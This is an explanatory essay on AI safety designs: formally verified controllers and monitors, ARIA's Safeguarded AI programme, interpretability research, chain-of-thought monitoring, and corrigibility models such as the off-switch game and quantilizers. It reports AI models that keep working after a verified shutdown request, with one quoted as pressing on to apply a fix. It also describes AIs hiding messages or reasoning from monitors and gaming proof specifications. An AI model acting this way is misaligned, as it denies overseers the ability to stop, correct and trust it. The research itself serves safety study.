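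Real disturbances rarely have such a firm limit, but a certificate can also bound the probability of a blackout. The AI could give every state of the grid a risk score that is never negative and is at least 1 in any blackout. The checker then confirms that, with this controller, the expected score never rises from one second to the next. If the grid starts with a score of one in a million, the probability that it ever reaches a blackout is at most one in a million, because a higher probability would push the expected score above its starting value.

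Once the certificate passes, engineers can connect the controller to the grid, along with a monitor and a simpler backup controller. The monitor checks whether the grid's behavior stays within the range the model allows. Suppose a power station fails and the frequency changes by 0.3 hertz in one second. The model doesn't allow for a change that large, so the proof no longer applies. But the deviation is at most 0.4 hertz, which is still within the limit, and the monitor can switch control to the backup. If the frequency changed by 0.6 hertz instead, the deviation could reach 0.7 hertz, which is over the limit, before the backup could act.

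The backup has to do more than switch the system off, because suddenly shutting down a power grid or a moving car would be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the backup its own, smaller specification and a model that assumes less about the world. With a good backup, the main controller may not need to be proved safe for all time. It can be enough to show, before each step, that the backup could still return the grid to a safe state afterwards. Operators can also approve a controller for a limited period, after which it must be approved again or hand control to the backup.

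### Why checking is easier than finding

The certificate in the toy example is a single number that anyone could find by trial and error. A real grid has thousands of variables that affect one another, so finding a certificate for it could require an enormous search. Checking one is much easier, because the checker only has to confirm the steps it receives. Similarly, finding two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 is right takes only a moment.

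Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check formal proofs. People can read and test a program that short without having to understand the proof or the AI that found it. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann proposes training a neural network to act as the certificate for systems too complicated for a handwritten one. The AI does the difficult search, and a small, trusted checker confirms the result.

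A valid proof still leaves an untrustworthy AI some influence. If 1,000 plans meet the specification, the AI can pick the one that best suits its own goals, or use its choice to pass a message of about ten bits to another AI. One remedy is to require a second proof that no other answer meets the specification. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse. Few practical problems have just one acceptable answer, though a specification can sometimes create one, for example by asking for the cheapest safe plan.

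### How large a network can be verified

If the grid controller is a neural network, the verifier has to show that its corrections are good enough for every deviation in the band. There are infinitely many deviations, so the verifier works with ranges. Suppose one unit in the network computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier passes this range to the next layer and continues until it has a range for the network's output.

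The ranges tend to become too wide because the method allows combinations of values that can't occur together. When that happens, the best tools split the problem into smaller cases and try each separately. The number of cases can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools for verifying neural networks. One group of problems used 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a time limit of about two minutes per question. They proved that the required property held in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. When researchers first attempted these problems, some took days and some never finished.

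The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The questions about it ranged from whether changing a single pixel could alter its answer to whether small changes to all 150,528 input values could. Its inclusion shows that researchers are attempting to verify networks of this size, but not that the tools could answer every question. Transformers like those in frontier models are especially hard to verify. For one group of problems, researchers built two image-classifying transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each. They reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make the networks easier to verify, and the networks classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

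Training a network to be easier to verify also tends to make it less accurate. One such classifier got 83.5% of ordinary test images right, but the winning tool could prove for only 66.0% of the images that the answer was right and would stay the same under very small changes to the pixels. For a version built to withstand larger changes, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

The tools also make mistakes. In the contest's main track, eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or reported a counterexample without supplying it. The winner did so once. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds, so that nobody has to trust the tool.

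Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the contest. "A small change to the picture won't change the label" is also a much simpler property than "this answer won't hurt anyone". In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that the weights of even a small language model are completely intractable to reason about. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI largely agree. They would verify the plan, program or small controller that a large model produces, not the model itself. Some of the contest's problems involved checking whether networks that predict how to run a power system respect limits on voltage and on the load each line can carry. Those networks had up to 680,000 parameters, which might be enough for some controllers.

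### Tegmark and Omohundro's "only path"

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, who wrote the early paper on AI drives, had already proposed a stronger version of the idea in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They want proofs built into much of the world's technology, and they call this the only path that guarantees safe control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

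Their plan relies on "proof-carrying code", an idea from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it follows certain rules. Computer chips would not run powerful software without such a proof, and other equipment would have similar checks. If terrorists tried to use AI to make and spread a virus, the design software would not produce it, the DNA synthesiser would not make it, and the drones would not fly. Unlike Bengio's predictor, this plan is aimed at misuse as well as misalignment.

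Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs would mostly not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful methods, and AI would then rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof attached. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could compete with machine learning at the things machine learning does best. People were trying to write rules for translating languages long before neural networks, and Tegmark and Omohundro accept that networks now translate better than anything humans know how to program.

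The word "only" is also too strong. They argue that if no proof of safety exists, a malicious AGI will very probably find a way in. That is a sensible attitude to security, but Pérez-Acle showed that some safe programs have no proof of safety, and a system can be safe enough even if no one can prove it. A proof would be much better evidence than a record of failed attacks, if people could get one for the property they care about.

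The DNA synthesiser shows how much depends on which property has to be proved. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving that a new sequence is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more modest rule, that a machine provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Computers are good at comparing sequences with a list, but a newly invented pathogen would not be on it. Allowing only sequences on an approved list would stop new pathogens too, but it would also stop scientists from making anything new, however harmless, until somebody approved it.

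### When the world model leaves something out

Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers checked the landing software with formal verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification. The proof covered only the code, so it would have been just as valid if a faulty transistor had caused a crash. Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI think this limit applies to every physical system, because people can prove things about a model but can only gather evidence that the model matches the world.

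Some invented numbers show how serious this is. Suppose engineers prove that, according to the model, the probability of a disaster is at most one in a million. They also think there is a 1% chance that the model omits something vital, and they can't say what would happen in that case. To be safe, they have to assume the worst:

total risk ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1%

The total is 10,000 times the figure in the proof. Lowering the proven figure to one in a billion would barely change the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the model. The total would fall to about 0.01% if only one omission in a hundred led to disaster, or if a monitor caught the other 99 in time. But the engineers would have to estimate that fraction from tests or judgement, which the proof was supposed to replace.

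A proof's guarantee weakens as the period it covers gets longer. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step lasts an hour, that minimum is 99.998% for a day but only 99.1% for a year. Renewing a controller's approval every day helps only if the operators use each day's observations to correct the model.

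Hatfield-Dodds concludes that the approach only moves the problem, because people still have to be convinced that the world model is good enough. They might do better to study the threats directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

Supporters reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true and useful even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Engineers can leave out much detail as long as the model's ranges are wide enough to cover what happens. But very wide ranges may make every useful action look dangerous, and some critics don't believe anyone can find ranges that are both safe and useful for something as complicated as human psychology.

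Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least states them openly. An outside expert can object to a written assumption, such as that demand never changes by more than a certain amount, much more easily than to an unwritten one. This seems right, and it addresses part of Hatfield-Dodds's complaint, because building the model is itself a way of studying the threats, but it doesn't reduce the remaining 1%.

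They also reply that an AI that could take over the world would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if AI can be that dangerous, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This reply is less convincing, because Guaranteed Safe AI needs a model that people can audit, and the dangerous AI's model might consist of billions of weights that nobody can read. The existence of such a model would not show that an auditable one is possible.

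The objection matters less for some tasks, such as running power grids, which engineers understand well, have decades of records on, and can equip with a backup. Even supporters consider formal verification a poor way to make a general chatbot safe, because a conversation can be about anything and its effects depend on what the listener does next. They hope instead to build many separate systems for grids, supply chains, factories and software, each with its own model. These would cover a lot of valuable work but leave out much of what people now use frontier models for.

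### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of these ideas. Dalrymple was its first director. In his 2024 plan, frontier models would help experts build a "gatekeeper" that would assess the consequences of an AI agent's actions and ensure the agent stayed within agreed limits.

The programme had three parts, each intended to prove a different group of sceptics wrong. One would build a language and software that let experts who weren't mathematicians describe their systems and define what "safe" meant for those systems. Another would use machine learning to train a controller that came with a guarantee and still performed better than controllers without one. The third would get an organisation to use such a system in its operations. Dalrymple hoped that if all this worked, governments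 and companies might agree to use very powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main phase of the machine-learning part before choosing anyone to do the work. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He now expected ordinary progress to soon supply many of the abilities the programme had planned to fund, and thought he would probably have rejected all the applicants. When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately. The £18 million went to the software tools instead.

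Ammann had become director by May 2026, when she published a new plan for the programme, which runs until the end of 2027. Her second reason for the change was that an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore try to make society harder to attack, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

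An earlier American military programme had already produced good evidence that verified software can resist attack. Expert hackers tried to break into systems that included a crewed helicopter, and the verified components withstood the attempts. But the proofs took so much skilled work that few others did the same. Ammann is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

ARIA stopped paying for the machine learning because it expected to get the abilities for free, and it still lists energy grids as a possible application. The change of course is therefore not evidence that gatekeepers can't work. But ARIA cancelled the part that would have tested whether an AI with a guarantee could outperform one without. Secure software would make it harder for a rogue AI or a criminal to take over a power station, but it would not make the AI itself safer, and an AI with permission to run the power station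 could still run it badly.

### AI-written proofs

Part of ARIA's bet has already turned out to be right. When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023, the best systems could prove 82.6% of the theorems in one standard test, mostly results that people had already proved. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

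Nobody has to read 17 million lines to know that the theorem is true, because a simple checker can confirm the proof. Guaranteed Safe AI is supposed to work the same way, with an AI doing a search too long for people to do and a simple checker confirming the result. In mathematics and software, it is now hard to maintain the common objection that AI would become good enough at proofs only when it was already too dangerous to use. AI is also helping to write the verifiers. The makers of Vibecheck, which came second in the contest that Ladner and colleagues ran, had AI write its code, and the tool made no recorded errors in the main track.

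Proofs are also harder to cheat on than tests. A programming agent can pass tests by writing code that works only for the tested cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case. For this reason, ARIA hopes that AI companies will use its proof checker in training.

The agent can still exploit a gap in the specification. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of names, with a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification should also have required that the output contain the same names as the input. A more capable AI would be better at finding gaps like this, and a valid proof might make people less likely to look for them.

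A real system could fail in the same way. Tegmark and Omohundro report that for 15 years the code that protected America's nuclear missiles against an unauthorised launch was "00000000". Even if engineers had proved that the lock opened only for the correct code, anyone who guessed eight zeros could have opened it.

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, even though nobody has proved it. Proving a power grid safe is different mainly because nobody has an equally clear statement of what a safe AI would do, and a model of the grid, unlike the definition of a prime number, is never finished. AI can help write both the specification and the model, for instance by finding cases where two versions of a specification disagree and asking people which they prefer. But if AI writes the specification as well as the proof, people have to check the specification very carefully, because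 the proof checker can't detect a wrong specification.

Ammann accepts this. She writes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of her programme is to develop ways for people to examine both. Another part is to show that a proof applies to the machine actually in use, which may require tamper-proof hardware and regular inspections. She also wants the people a system affects to have a say in its specification. For example, the specification for a power grid has to include a rule about whose power to cut first when the grid can't supply everyone.

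## Can an AI be built so that people can read how it works?

Guaranteed Safe AI mostly checks what a neural network produces and doesn't explain how the network works. Interpretability researchers want to find out how a network reaches its answers. They usually study already-trained networks, but some have tried to design networks that are easier to read from the start. In late 2026, others argued that ordinary networks had never been as hard to read as people thought.

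### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

Anyone who has a model's weights can look at every number in it, but working out what the numbers mean is hard. For each token, every neuron (one of the network's processing units) produces a number called its activation, and the obvious approach is to find out what makes each neuron active. Early attempts often failed. One neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that when Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

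The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping patterns, each spread across several neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts if their values are (1, 0) for "cat", (−0.5, 0.87) for "car" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "dog". The two values together identify the concept, but the first neuron has the same value for "car" and "dog", so nobody could tell them apart from that neuron alone.

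Researchers therefore began training a second network, usually a "sparse autoencoder", to translate the first network's activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easy to name, but they belong to the second network, which only approximates the first. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that sparse autoencoders and other popular methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

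A network designed to be readable should avoid this problem, because people would be reading the parts that the network actually uses.

### Removing most of the connections

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent the tangle by removing nearly all of a network's connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many others.

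The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest "circuit", a set of connected parts that could still do the task when the team froze everything else at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and nine connections. An early layer computes two numbers. The first is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that number determines which mark comes next.

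Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far. The team predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close its brackets wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a failure that nobody had noticed is much better evidence that the team understood the circuit than a plausible explanation of why it works.

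Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many parameters. Interpreting each circuit by hand took a researcher roughly a day.

The researchers don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. They want instead to make sparse models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for the same circuits in larger ordinary networks. They could also train a sparse model to mirror how an existing model handles one important subject, such as deception. In an early test, they changed a readable part of a sparse model and made the corresponding change in an ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose the other type of quotation mark.

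### Forcing predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes a network express its conclusions in concepts that people can name before it gives an answer. The company Guide Labs used one in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that it describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Its software first labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, and the model learned to predict which ones applied. Before the model chooses a token, it has to rebuild its internal vector (a long list of numbers) as a sum:

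h = k + u + ε

Here k combines the named concepts, u combines about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own, and ε is the remainder. The network's last step is linear, so every possible token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. In an invented example, "insulin" scores 5 because "diabetes" contributes 2.5, "medication" 1, the unnamed concepts 1 and the remainder 0.5. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token.

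This design adds much less overhead than sparsity. The concept layer takes up 4% of the model's parameters, and Guide Labs found that the accuracy lost by using it did not grow across a thousandfold range of computing power. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But it is far smaller than a frontier model, and nobody has tried the method at frontier scale.

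The named and unnamed concepts together account for about 88% of the scores. Guide Labs kept the remainder because the model lost too much ability without it. The 88% figure also overstates how readable the model is, because people still have to work out what the unnamed concepts mean. The concept layer comes after the whole transformer, so it shows which concepts led to a word but not how the transformer arrived at them. If the model recommended a dangerous drug, the layer might show "medication" and "reassurance" without showing whether the model had made a mistake or was trying to mislead.

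The named concepts in *Steerling-8B* affect its decisions, because every score is a sum that includes them. This addresses an objection, made in a forum post about the model, that training a model to match labels could make it look readable while the concepts had no effect. But a concept can come to carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which researchers call concept leakage. Guide Labs tried to limit this by often replacing the model's own concept values with the correct labels during training.

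Researchers can partly check a concept's name by turning the concept up, which is called steering, and seeing whether the text changes to match. In a late version from the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. The failures were among the less common concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt gave better results overall, because steering made the writing worse. Guide Labs later trained the model specifically to respond to steering.

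### Code and human-sized steps

Max Tegmark's group has tried to replace the trained network altogether with a Python program. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues trained very small networks that read their input one step at a time and keep a memory from one step to the next. One task was to add two binary numbers. The memory only has to record whether to carry a 1, so its many slightly different values fall into two clusters, which software can label 0 and 1. The software then lists what the network does for each combination of memory and input, searches for a short formula that gives the same results, and writes that formula in Python.

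The method solved 32 of 62 such tasks. GPT-4, then a leading model, solved 30 by writing code directly, but failed on 13 that the method solved. People can read the resulting programs, and a verifier can check them. But the method works only on tasks that have a short, exact procedure, and recognising sarcasm may not have one. Frontier models have also become much better at writing small programs since then. Converting a network into a program would be most valuable for skills that neither people nor AI can write down, and those are probably the hardest to convert.

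In 2023 Conjecture, a company in London, proposed making a system's reasoning readable without making its networks readable. Its founders, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, called this cognitive emulation. Developers would build an AI's abilities out of steps like those a person would take, such as finding a law, summarising it and applying it to a case. Language models would do only small jobs within this structure. A reviewer could follow the record of these steps as they might follow a colleague's working, and the system should fail in roughly the ways people do. Bengio's Explainer has a similar appeal because it proposes readable hypotheses for the Predictor to check.

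It is hard to choose how large each step should be. If one step is "write the best plan", the record leaves out most of the thinking. If the steps are tiny, the system may lose the skills that networks learn but nobody can describe, and those skills are much of the reason people use frontier models. In December 2024 Conjecture published a roadmap that presented the idea as "cognitive software". It has not published a system of this kind that rivals a frontier model, so there is no measured loss in performance to compare with those of the other designs.

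### Reasoning in text or in vectors

People can already read some of a frontier model's reasoning, because the model writes it out before answering. In a standard transformer, this text is part of the calculation. While the model processes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model has to write a result down to send it back to the first layer. On a long problem, the important intermediate results therefore tend to appear in words.

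But a token can't hold much information. Steerling-8B has a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens, so each one carries at most about 17 bits. An internal vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits. A model that fed the vector straight back into its first layer could keep far more information, but people would have to work out what the vectors meant before they could read its reasoning.

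In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a small model to reason in its internal states instead of in written words. It got 97.0% correct on a logic puzzle that required searching through possibilities, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. On school mathematics it did worse, with 34.1% compared with 42.9%. The puzzle result shows why a company might want to switch, though it doesn't show that frontier companies will.

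In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, including Bengio, called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity for safety. That opportunity would disappear if models reasoned in vectors instead of text. Reinforcement learning could also make reasoning gradually less readable, since rewarding right answers doesn't require the reasoning to stay clear. And if developers rewarded reasoning for looking harmless, a model could learn to write harmless-looking text that no longer matched what it was doing.

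Written reasoning is already an incomplete record. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) gave models test questions with hints added. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Using a hint takes few steps, though, so a model has little need to write them down. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught much more misbehaviour than one that saw only its actions and answers. It also found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time had not made reasoning much harder to monitor.

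Findings from 2026 are less reassuring. AISI concluded in December that AI systems were becoming harder to monitor. In July, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers had found reasoning inside models that never appeared in what the models wrote. The researchers used a new technique that picks out the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Some reasoning therefore already happens in vectors, but people may be able to learn to read at least part of it.

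None of this work gives a date by which readable reasoning will end. How long it lasts depends largely on what companies choose to build. They could commit to models that reason in text, even if reasoning in vectors turned out to be faster or more capable.

### The neuron findings of 2026

Cammarata now thinks that he and much of the field misread the early evidence for superposition. He did preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting neurons' positive and negative activations separately. From these, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand another 2–4%.

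In his account, much of the apparent confusion comes from neurons that begin responding to new text because it is associated with text they already respond to. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

He also went back to InceptionV1, the image network that had convinced many researchers that neurons were unreadable. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had made sense. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary improvements that engineers had since invented to help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of those neurons became easy to interpret. Design still mattered, but engineers had made these changes to improve performance, and the readability was a side effect.

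Other groups have found supporting evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

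In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested how well neurons in a different Qwen model can be described. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That is a fairly easy comparison, because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. When the neuron was strongly active, the simulation undid 73% of the damage that a replacement could undo.

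Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single job, and he advises against reading much into the exact number. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees that neurons probably don't use superposition, but expects it in the shared channel that carries information between layers. If Linsefors is right, people could read what each neuron does and still have trouble following the signals between neurons.

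There are also a great many neurons to read. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested, and the model's predictions got only 2.9% worse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token when allowed the same loss of accuracy. In Google's Gemma 3 series, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons.

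If the neuron findings hold, a concept bottleneck adds less than it once seemed to. Its main attraction is that people can read its parts and use them to steer the model, and ordinary neurons may allow both without making the model less capable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as methods that need special training. A bottleneck would still offer exact sums over concepts that somebody chose in advance.

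Sparse networks offer small circuits, which readable neurons don't. A person can follow 12 parts and nine connections but not 286,000 neurons, although the first figure is for a single simple task and the second is for predicting text in general. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also reports that many weights in sparse models have a clear meaning, which is not true of ordinary models. But nobody can afford a frontier model of this kind. For now, researchers would probably do more good by spending their money on reading the models that companies already use, with small sparse networks as practice.

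### From reading to safety

Reading a model can reveal faults that tests miss. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge and then check that it no longer answers questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of these models and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone relying on test scores alone would have thought the models were safe. Examining neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

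Safety depends most on how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, where an explanation may stop working. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes that an explanation is useful if it predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does, and suggests testing this on nonsense text, malicious prompts and patterns the model has to learn on the spot. The circuit for nested lists passed a small version of this test when it predicted a previously unknown failure. An equivalent success for a frontier model would be to predict from its neurons that it will cheat on a kind of task it has never seen.

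A readable AI could also produce more than people can read. Steerling-8B is limited to 160 concepts per token, but an answer of 1,000 tokens could still involve 160,000 entries. People would need AI to go through them and report anything suspicious, as Tigges and colleagues already use agents to describe neurons. This again raises Yampolskiy's question of who checks the checker, though a weaker and better-understood model could do much of the checking.

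Developers would also be tempted to train a model until the suspicious readings disappeared. As with rewarding harmless-looking reasoning, this could change the readings without changing the behaviour. It is safer to keep some ways of reading a model out of its training, so that they remain an independent check.

Even if people could read an AI's workings perfectly, they would gain only knowledge. If the AI had a legible plan to prevent its own shutdown, its operators would still need to notice the plan in time and be able to stop it.

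## Can an AI that acts be designed to accept correction and limit its effects?

Today's agents usually stop when an authorised person tells them to, but not always. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and tested how seven models responded. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the person in charge. In 63,000 trials, the models failed to stop 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B failed most often, at 11.7% on the command-line tasks. Some models confirmed the signature but kept working, citing unfinished work. Told in a shutdown request that the budget was nearly spent, Kimi K3 responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

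An agent that stops for anyone is also a problem, because a stranger could sabotage it. On the command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5 stopped for every genuine request when it could check the signature, but failed to stop for 23% of them when it could not. It ignored 31 of 32 fake requests that the researchers hid in files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of them.

These figures describe the trained habits of models that people can still oversee. The habits might not last in a much more capable agent, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Some researchers therefore want to design agents that gain nothing by resisting correction, while others want to limit the harm an agent can do when its goal is wrong.

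### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell proposes that AI should pursue what people want without assuming it already knows what that is. He and his colleagues model this as an "assistance game", in which a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The machine treats what the person does, including reaching for the off switch, as evidence of those preferences.

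Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a simple case in which a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the robot believes the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average. If the person always judges correctly, waiting brings +10 in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, for an average of 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving the off switch alone, even without a special rule telling it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfect judge, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action might turn out either good or bad.

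Real people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so the robot waits only if the person errs less than 1% of the time. In this example, the robot defers only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is.

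For a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, the general result is

incentive to wait = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² measures how uncertain that estimate is. E[π′(U)] is how sharply the person's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for the person's decision when it is more uncertain and when the person's judgement is better.

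Sometimes a machine shouldn't defer to a person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not let the toddler switch it off. But a very capable AI might come to refuse to let adults switch it off too, and might be wrong to do so.

Designers can't fix this by keeping the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating the robot's uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also point out that if the robot has other ways to learn what people want, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that when the person and the AI each know things the other doesn't, giving either of them more information can make the AI defer more or less, so greater transparency won't necessarily make an assistant more willing to wait.

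### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit how hard an agent pursues its goal. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring option is dangerous if the score leaves something out. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

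Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action that a fairly safe source, such as a human trader, might take. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 0.01, it behaves roughly like the trader on their best day in a hundred.

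Keeping 1% of the probability and scaling it back up to 100% makes each remaining action 100 times as likely as before. All other actions become impossible. So for any disaster,

P(disaster with the quantilizer) ≤ (1/q) × P(disaster with the base distribution)

If a human trader's decision has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10,000 chance. This limit holds even if nobody has defined or thought of the catastrophe, which is a great advantage over a written specification.

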